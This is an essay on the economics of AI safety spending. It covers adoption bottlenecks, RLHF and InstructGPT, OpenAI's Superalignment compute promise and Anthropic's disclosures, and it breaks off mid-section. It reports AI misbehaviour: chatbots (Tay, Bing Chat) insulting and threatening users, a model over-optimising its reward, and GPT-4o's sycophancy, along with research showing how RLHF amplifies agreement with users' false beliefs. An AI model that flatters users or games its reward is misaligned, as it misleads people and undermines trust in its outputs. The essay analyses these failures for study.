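# Bottlenecks in AI adoption and investment in AI safety

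## What it means for safety spending to follow a bottleneck

AI safety spending is the money that companies, investors and governments put into making artificial intelligence reliable, secure and controllable. It pays for work ranging from testing a customer-service chatbot before launch to studying whether a future system could escape human control. Companies fund this work for several reasons, including commercial ones. If safety worries keep customers from using a product, resolving those worries brings in sales. This motive might explain most of the spending, in which case companies would pay for safety mainly when a lack of it keeps AI from being used, and lose interest once something else is the obstacle.

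If safety spending follows a bottleneck in AI adoption, it depends on customers' hesitation. Safety budgets would lose a reason to grow whenever AI became easier to adopt, no matter how dangerous the systems were by then.

### The most binding constraint

The idea of a bottleneck used here comes from development economics, where it is usually called the binding constraint. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed it as a guide for governments of poorer countries, which had tried long lists of standard market reforms, often with disappointing growth. They argued that because political capital is scarce, a government should use it on the constraint whose easing would do the most good.

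Their formal version starts from an economy with many distortions, such as taxes or market failures. Each one opens a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the person doing it. Write τⱼ for the size of distortion j, u for welfare and gᵢ for the gap in activity i. The effect of a small change in one distortion is then

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂τⱼ

λⱼ is the direct gain from reducing distortion j a little. The sum is the knock-on effects on every other distorted activity, which can add to the gain or cancel it. Hausmann and his co-authors thought these effects were nearly impossible to work out in advance, so they recommended ranking constraints by λ alone and starting with the largest, where the direct gain is most likely to outweigh the knock-on effects.

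The bottleneck in AI adoption is the most binding constraint, the one whose easing would most increase the use of AI at a given time. An obstacle can be large, expensive and widely complained about without being the bottleneck. Similarly, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but removing the tax will do almost nothing if nobody there wants to invest.

Suppose AI could do 1,000 of a firm's tasks. The security department has approved 300 of them, and the budget covers 600. A task can run only if AI can do it, security has approved it, and the budget covers it, so the firm deploys min(1000, 300, 600) = 300 tasks.

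| Change | AI could do | Approved | Budget covers | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Better model | 1,200 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Larger budget | 1,000 | 300 | 800 | 300 |
| 100 more approvals | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| 300 more approvals | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 400 more approvals | 1,000 | 700 | 600 | 600 |

Suppose each deployed task saves the firm $5,000 a year. At the start, the firm would pay up to $500,000 a year for security work that clears another 100 tasks, and nothing for a better model. Once approvals reach 600, the budget limits deployment, so the firm has no reason to spend more on security. It still has to pay for the monitoring and repeat tests that keep its 600 approvals valid.

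In practice, one input can often partly substitute for another. A firm short of approvals can hire people to check the AI's output, and a more reliable model may need fewer checks. Economists represent this by replacing the minimum with an average that leans toward the smallest figure. The harmonic mean is a simple choice, and for the same firm it gives 3 / (1/1000 + 1/300 + 1/600) = 500 deployments. The result can exceed 300 because the three figures now measure how much of each input the firm has and are no longer hard ceilings. Another 100 approvals add about 81 deployments, while the same increase in the budget adds about 21, and in the model's abilities about 8. Approvals remain the bottleneck, but the other inputs are worth paying for too. When approvals have reached 600, a further 100 still add about 40 deployments, so safety spending is likely to taper off after the bottleneck moves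 rather than stop suddenly.

As in the formula, easing one limit can tighten another. A more capable model may act on its own across many of a firm's computer systems, which gives the security department more to examine.

### Finding the bottleneck

An outside observer doesn't have the three numbers in the table, so Hausmann and colleagues looked at what people would pay. In the 1990s Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, and a shortage of savings could have explained slow growth in either. But in 1998 Brazil was paying a real overnight interest rate of more than 30 percent, while El Salvador's rates were among the lowest in the region and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, investment did not rise. A lack of savings was plausibly holding Brazil back, but it was not holding El Salvador back, so a campaign to raise saving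 there would have been wasted effort.

The same paper shows how a bottleneck moves. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Its institutions had been weak all along, but the economists think they became the bottleneck because the country had grown enough for them to matter.

Development banks adopted the method, but it has been messier in practice. In *Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman objected that it seldom yields priorities, because almost every issue turns out to be a major constraint in some context. In a later guide, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) offered strategies for finding the constraint but said these were not a step-by-step procedure. The same problem arises with AI adoption. Cost, missing skills, poor data, legal duties and security reviews all slow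 companies down, so an analyst could call any one of them the bottleneck and find a company to support the claim.

In growth diagnostics, a high price for savings is evidence that savings are the bottleneck. High safety spending can't serve as evidence that safety is the bottleneck, because safety spending would then follow the bottleneck by definition. The diagnosis has to rest on other evidence, such as a regulator withholding a permit or a finished product remaining unreleased. The best evidence is a jump in AI use soon after one limit eased while the others stayed the same.

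### Two kinds of safety spending

The security approvals in the example fall under deployment assurance, which is spending that makes a system reliable, secure or compliant enough for someone to buy and use. It typically covers testing, monitoring and certification. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a travel agency whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency has an obvious reason to pay for assurance, because bad advice would hurt its own reputation. The paper presents a formal model of commercial motives and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

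Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent AI from causing mass harm or escaping human control, whether or not a customer asks for it. Firms have a much weaker commercial reason to fund this work because most of the harm would fall on people who neither bought nor sold the system, which economists call an external cost. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by 96 experts, Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025) compared such harms to pollution and added that firms tend to spend too little on prevention when the consequences arrive long after the decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives another reason to expect a shortfall. Much safety work makes small improvements to established techniques, but exploratory research costs a lot up front and produces knowledge that rivals can use for free, so the market probably supplies too little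 of it.

We would therefore expect a company chasing sales to buy deployment assurance while safety worries hold sales back, and to fund catastrophic-risk research only as a by-product. The if-then commitments in frameworks published by several leading developers create an exception. For instance, a developer may commit to tightening security and restricting deployment if tests show that a model could give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Protection against a catastrophe then becomes a condition of deployment, so the developer has a commercial reason to pay for it. The strength of this incentive depends on whether developers keep their commitments when doing so would delay a release, and there is little outside evidence on that so far.

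The two kinds of safety spending are easier to separate in theory than in a budget. For example, a bank may insist on software that monitors an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with limited supervision, to catch outsiders who hijack the agent. The same software can catch an agent that is working against its own developer. One team builds the software and its cost is a single item in the accounts, though the engineers may care about the second use and the sales department about the first.

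Computing power makes the division even less clear. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats safety research, developing stronger models and serving customers as competing uses of the same chips. Gan quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Gan also notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable. A company could therefore report a large safety budget in good faith while another observer counted half of the same projects as product development. Based on the definition of catastrophic-risk research, it seems better to ask whether the work would continue if no customer wanted it.

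### What surveys, venture data and filings can show

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market "are currently lacking", so they reasoned from economic theory and other industries. A leading model is very expensive to develop but cheap to run. They cited an estimated $40 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, against a few cents per query. The leader in such a market can capture most of it, so a developer gains by cutting corners on testing if that puts it ahead. Airlines with thin margins sometimes did the same in the early days of commercial aviation. Bengio and colleagues also noted that a risky release can damage users' trust and the developer's reputation, which gives a patient firm a reason to invest in safety. They had no data to show which pressure is stronger.

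The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. Its chapters on institutional challenges and risk management do not repeat the remark, but they also report no direct study of safety investment. They still list how to get companies to adopt safety measures as a gap in the evidence. Economists have since written formal models of safety investment, but these predict what firms would do under stated assumptions and do not measure what firms have done. That leaves three indirect sources, each of which covers only part of the question.

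Surveys can cover many companies at once and collect information that no public record contains, such as why a project stalled. They often group the relevant policies, staff and tools under the name responsible AI. Many come from consultancies that also sell advice on AI governance and have an interest in finding that clients need more of it. The answers may still be true, but that interest can shape which questions the consultancy asks and which results it puts in the headline. When respondents tick security, cost and skills from a list, their answers also don't show which obstacle's removal would lead to more use. In the invented firm, managers might complain about the budget of 600 while the 300 approvals were holding them back. A survey comes closer to identifying the bottleneck if respondents must name a single main obstacle, or if the same firms are surveyed again after something has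 changed.

Venture capital data show how much investors paid, and when, for shares in companies that sell a remedy for a bottleneck. Because their own returns depend on it, investors have an incentive to predict correctly where customers will next get stuck. But the categories are loose. A database may file under AI safety a start-up that blocks malicious instructions to chatbots, another that prepares compliance documents and a third that studies the inner workings of neural networks, although only the last is likely to do much catastrophic-risk research. One very large deal can also make a single year's total look like a trend. The data leave out what established companies spend on their own staff, and they reflect what investors hope customers will buy, which may be far more than customers have bought.

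Company filings carry legal weight because companies can be penalized for misleading investors, but they rarely report safety as a separate cost. Companies usually include it in research and development, or in salaries and computing. Gan found that, according to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure covers training new models and everything else the company does for itself, and includes safety research without listing it separately. Gan's own model allocates 5 percent of computing power to safety, but that share comes from a scenario calibrated to a forecasting group's worked example, not from any company's accounts.

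Filings are also written with investors in mind. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, read it closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. This is one reader's judgment, but if he is right, a company may understate safety spending in a filing because investors would dislike it, whereas it has every reason to overstate that spending in its publicity.

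### Testing the explanation against its rivals

The years 2020 to 2026 offer a range of cases, from the first usable chatbots and robotaxis to models that developers held back in 2026. The same four questions apply to each:

1. What was the bottleneck at the time?
2. Did spending on safety rise while the bottleneck lasted?
3. Which kind of safety did the money buy?
4. Did the spending fall, or at least stop growing, when the bottleneck moved elsewhere?

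The fourth question matters most, because many other things could have made spending rise. It is also the hardest to answer. Contracts run for years, staff stay on, and existing approvals cost money to maintain indefinitely, so a decline may show up late or only as slower growth. If the bottleneck has not yet moved, the question cannot be answered, and the case can only partly support the explanation.

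The simplest alternative explanation for a rise in safety spending is a general boom in AI. When investors put money into the whole industry, safety teams grow along with sales teams and data centers, even without a bottleneck. A rise in total safety spending is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck caused it. If a company doubles its safety budget while its overall spending triples, safety's share of spending falls by a third. Where data are available, safety spending should be compared with total spending on AI.

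Incidents may also explain safety spending. A company whose product has hurt someone may spend heavily on safety out of shame or fear of lawsuits, even if customers keep buying. But an incident often leads to spending by creating a bottleneck. A regulator suspends a permit or buyers cancel, and the company spends on safety to regain the permit or the customers. If spending rose before any sale or permit was at risk, the incident itself is the better explanation.

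Law can also lead to safety spending, either as a bottleneck or as a separate cause. A rule that forbids deployment until a company has passed certain tests is a bottleneck. Other rules impose duties without delaying deployment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting. Spending to meet such duties should continue as long as the law is in force, regardless of demand.

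Some founders simply believe in the mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) notes that this obliges it to balance shareholders' interests with "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control for a long time through a special class of shares. A company like this might fund catastrophic-risk research that no customer has requested, and keep funding it after its products have become easy to sell. Its legal form doesn't guarantee this, because it requires a balance but doesn't set an amount of safety spending. If the spending continued even when it delayed a product or reduced the company's revenue, that would be evidence that the mission motivates it.

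## Human-feedback training and the first usable chatbots

In the first case, alignment research removed a bottleneck. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly. They began when there was hardly a market for chatbots, which shows that safety research can come before the commercial need for it.

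### Why earlier models were hard to sell

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter. Users set about corrupting it, and according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, it was soon producing racist and sexist slurs and was offline within 24 hours. Microsoft had a working chatbot and an audience for it, but could not control what it wrote. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported the apology by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, who wrote that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

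In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. The model wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding text that was often false, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had a more basic problem. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and did very well on standard language tests. But it had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Both responses are sensible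 ways to continue a page of exercises, but they are no use to a customer who wants a story or an explanation.

Customers could get better results by putting a few worked examples before each request, but this took skill and patience. In lecture slides on the same paper, McKinney and Zhang attribute GPT-3's limited public adoption to the difficulty of eliciting its capabilities. That is plausible, though OpenAI's caution may also have contributed. OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist for most of the time that Ouyang and colleagues were working, so low use of GPT-3 partly reflects restricted access.

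### How human-feedback training works

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, choosing people who did well on a test of spotting harmful text. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further in three steps.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses that contractors had written. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and others that contractors had made up.

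Next came rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers from the model and put them in order of preference. Ranking is quicker than writing, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs. The researchers used the comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score, r. It turns the scores of two answers into a prediction of which one a person would prefer:

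P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 percent. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of two makes it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The last step was reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgments could guide a much larger amount of training. For each answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximize was roughly

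r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability after the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model, and β sets its weight. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, has described a model that trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, it ended up writing about wedding parties.

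The first version also scored worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid any method with a high tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last training step, and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

### A smaller model that people preferred

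The researchers trained InstructGPT in three sizes and tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter version trained only by imitation. By this measure, they preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When they compared the two 175-billion-parameter models directly, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent when GPT-3 was given worked examples.

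To check whether the raters had simply rewarded their own tastes, the researchers hired a second group who had supplied no training data. This group had similar preferences. The prompts might also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written many of them for its earlier versions, but results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3. The raters had not written the prompts, however, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

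The safety gains were more mixed. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less without that request, and much more when asked for toxic text. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. During training, the researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and they thought the greatest limitation was perhaps that the models usually followed instructions even when the result could hurt someone. The method mainly made the models more useful and reliable, which is closer to deployment assurance than to catastrophic-risk research.

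Training InstructGPT also took much less computing than training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. The final 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model took 60, plus 4.9 for the imitation step, or about 1.8 percent as much. These figures leave out the contractors' wages and the experimental runs, but the researchers reported that even with those included, the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's.

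Removing a bottleneck can therefore be worth a great deal and cost very little. In the invented firm of the previous section, the value of extra deployments is the most the firm would pay for security work, but the actual price may be far lower. If other safety bottlenecks resemble this one, safety's share of total spending could stay small even while safety is the main thing holding AI back. Ouyang and colleagues similarly concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This conclusion fits the view that alignment was the bottleneck, although it came from the team whose work would have received the money.

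### Whether RLHF served safety or sales

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which applied a similar method to a newer model and was free to use on a simple chat page. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people concerned about AI risk saw the release as a disaster because it drew money and competitors into the race to build stronger systems, and they partly blamed RLHF.

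Christiano (2023) defended this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it toward the ones they judge well. He expected this to break down eventually, since people cannot always evaluate an action's consequences and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. Researchers had to make the basic version work before they could study how it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same components.

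He thought the commercial effect was small because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He guessed that his own involvement in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He added that slowing progress now might only make it faster and more abrupt later, leaving less time to study systems that were close to being dangerous.

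Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed. He had argued for two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", and he took ChatGPT as confirmation. No comparable product had appeared in the more than two years since GPT-3. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, he knew of no other lab focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that a free chat page had let the public see progress it had missed.

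Much of the disagreement is about how well imitation would have worked by itself. InstructGPT offers some evidence against Christiano, since raters preferred the fully trained model to the imitation model of the same size 73 percent of the time. But the raters may have preferred it only slightly, and Christiano had seen comparisons of two later OpenAI models that suggested only a modest gain from reinforcement learning.

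Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare, because a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, as Microsoft had learned with Tay. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's next prominent chatbot, Bing Chat, which threatened and insulted some users in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as evidence that the cheaper alternatives could not produce a viable product. Others in the discussion thought that poor training data could explain the failure equally well, and there is no way to tell which explanation is right without Microsoft's training records.

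Habryka and Christiano narrowed their differences on investment. Habryka had been thinking of all AI spending in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion figure came to 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later without the ChatGPT release, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates were rough guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was one part.

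Another reader objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers gained nothing by doing it for them. Christiano answered that doing it sooner left more time for the next steps. This is a fair reply, but an earlier method also means an earlier product, so his argument holds only if the head start helped alignment more than sales. He conceded that the follow-up methods he had hoped for needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited and worked on something else.

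The complaint about drawing safety researchers into product work is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's alignment team wrote the InstructGPT paper and tested its methods on a commercial service. The team considered this an advantage because real customers gave them quick feedback on what worked. Critics objected that talented people were solving problems a company would have paid to solve anyway. Christiano thought the strongest argument against the work was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all, whether or not they used RLHF.

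The two sides disagreed less than they may have realized about where the money came from. Christiano wrote that his team was doing this work before it was a big deal commercially, and Habryka complained that safety researchers had made it commercially important. If both are right, concern about alignment explains why the research began, and the bottleneck explains why companies adopted it so quickly. OpenAI's later pledge of computing power for long-term alignment research has a separate history. RLHF became a routine part of making products. By 2025 OpenAI was retraining ChatGPT's main model every few months, with human feedback as one of several inputs.

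### When users approve of the wrong thing

Another criticism in the 2023 debate was that RLHF teaches a model to avoid answers that look bad, but some bad answers look fine. Christiano agreed but thought researchers could still study such failures. OpenAI provided a very public example of one in 2025.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement,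 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update had done well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

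OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is less forgiving. It traces the first signs of the problem to March, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had won in testing because users came back more often, and return rates had become a key measure of success. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI put users' reactions ahead of its testers' doubts.

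Customers and alignment researchers had mostly wanted the same thing from GPT-3. People disliked a model that ignored their instructions, so making it more obedient improved both the product and its alignment. The flattering version of GPT-4o, however, was easy to deploy and popular in tests, so there was no bottleneck for safety spending to remove. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch after an embarrassing failure, which fits the explanation that incidents drive safety investment better than the explanation that bottlenecks do.

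The problem extends beyond one company. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. For one set of prompts, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

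They also ran experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one became about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. These are stated intentions after a single conversation, so they may not predict what people actually do. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. The researchers concluded that developers may have little incentive to fix the problem.

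Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. Consider prompts in which a user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. With r for the reward and β for the penalty weight, as before, ideal training changes the share of agreeing answers by

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average are over the answers the model gave before this training. The share rises if agreeing answers tend to be among the ones with high rewards. For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction. With β = 1, training raises the share to about 40 percent. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, it reaches about 65 percent. If corrections get the extra point instead,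 the share falls to 8 percent at β = 1. The training amplifies whatever the raters preferred, so it can also make a model more honest.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement with users' mistakes by scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing such a mistake. Agreeing answers got a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

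They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to like hearing their false beliefs confirmed. They have not tested this, but it would help explain what happened to GPT-4o. The contractors who trained InstructGPT mostly rated answers to other people's questions, while ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own.

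Shortly after the GPT-4o withdrawal, experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Shapira and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. In the example above, that penalty is one point, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. They would also have to be willing to make their chatbots less pleasing to users.

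## What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised and disclosed about safety budgets

In July 2023, eight months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

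The promised research was about catastrophic risk. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to keep a superintelligent AI from "going rogue", but nobody could yet build or sell such a system, so a bottleneck in adoption doesn't explain the promise. Belief in the mission might explain it, as might publicity, since a promise of this size made OpenAI look responsible. How the company treated the team afterward is better evidence of its priorities.

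### A safety team short of chips

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

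Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work said its compute budget never came close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but these people said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. One said the shortage kept the team from trying its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's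 share at 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Office politics may have contributed. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom OpenAI rehired after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work. Kahn's sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and five of them said the shortage got worse after the vote. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the vote and Sutskever's absence can't be the whole reason.

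Scarce chips are a simpler explanation. Once human-feedback training had made chatbots easy to use, OpenAI needed chips both to serve its many new users and to train the next model, so compute had probably become the bottleneck. In the first section's invented firm, security work relieved the bottleneck, so each extra approval brought in money. Superalignment instead used up scarce chips and gave OpenAI nothing to sell in the near future, so giving it chips meant forgoing a lot of revenue. If companies fund safety mainly to remove obstacles to deployment, we would expect them to cut this kind of research first.

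Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in public. They wanted a "harmony of safety and capabilities" and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn's summary of their plans, the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Such testing can reveal serious dangers, but it is closer to deployment assurance than Superalignment's work was, and a company has to do much of it before a launch anyway.

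Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. They would have been hard to replace with money alone, because few people had experience in this work.

### Why a fixed promise shrinks

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, an amount that did not grow with the company. If it had secured 100 units, the promise would be 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, the promised compute would fall from 5 percent of the total in the first year to about 0.2 percent in the fourth.

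| Year | Compute used | Fixed promise | Share of use | 20% of each year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 800 |

A reader who took "20 percent" to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing would have expected 800 units, 40 times what the company had promised.

Compute spending could realistically triple each year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had promised 20 percent of its 2023 compute spending to safety, that sum would have covered less than one day of its compute spending in that quarter. The amount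 of computing has probably grown even faster than spending, because chips now do more work per dollar.

A smaller share doesn't have to mean less research. Five units in the fourth year provide at least as many calculations as five units in the first. Some safety work, such as studying small models, can continue with a steady supply of compute. But Superalignment wanted to learn how to control the strongest systems, and experiments on those require more compute as the systems grow.

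It was also unclear how to count the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. In the table's units, the first reading gives 80 units in total and the other two give 20. The four years run until July 2027, so under the third reading OpenAI could have provided almost nothing by May 2024 and still kept its promise. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count other teams' work toward the 20 percent.

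The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is hard to interpret for the same reason. It would be well short of the 5 percent that an even pace requires in the first year of the example, but 1.7 percent would be exactly on schedule in the second. The account from Kahn's sources is more damaging to OpenAI because they compared the team's budget with the compute secured by July 2023, the base OpenAI had named. OpenAI may still have meant to catch up later, but disbanding the team after ten months makes that harder to believe.

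### Anthropic's accounts and its safety research

Anthropic has disclosed more, partly because it wanted to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The same week, it published a post arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, noted that the timing was awkward because public investors want to see expensive compute turned into revenue every quarter.

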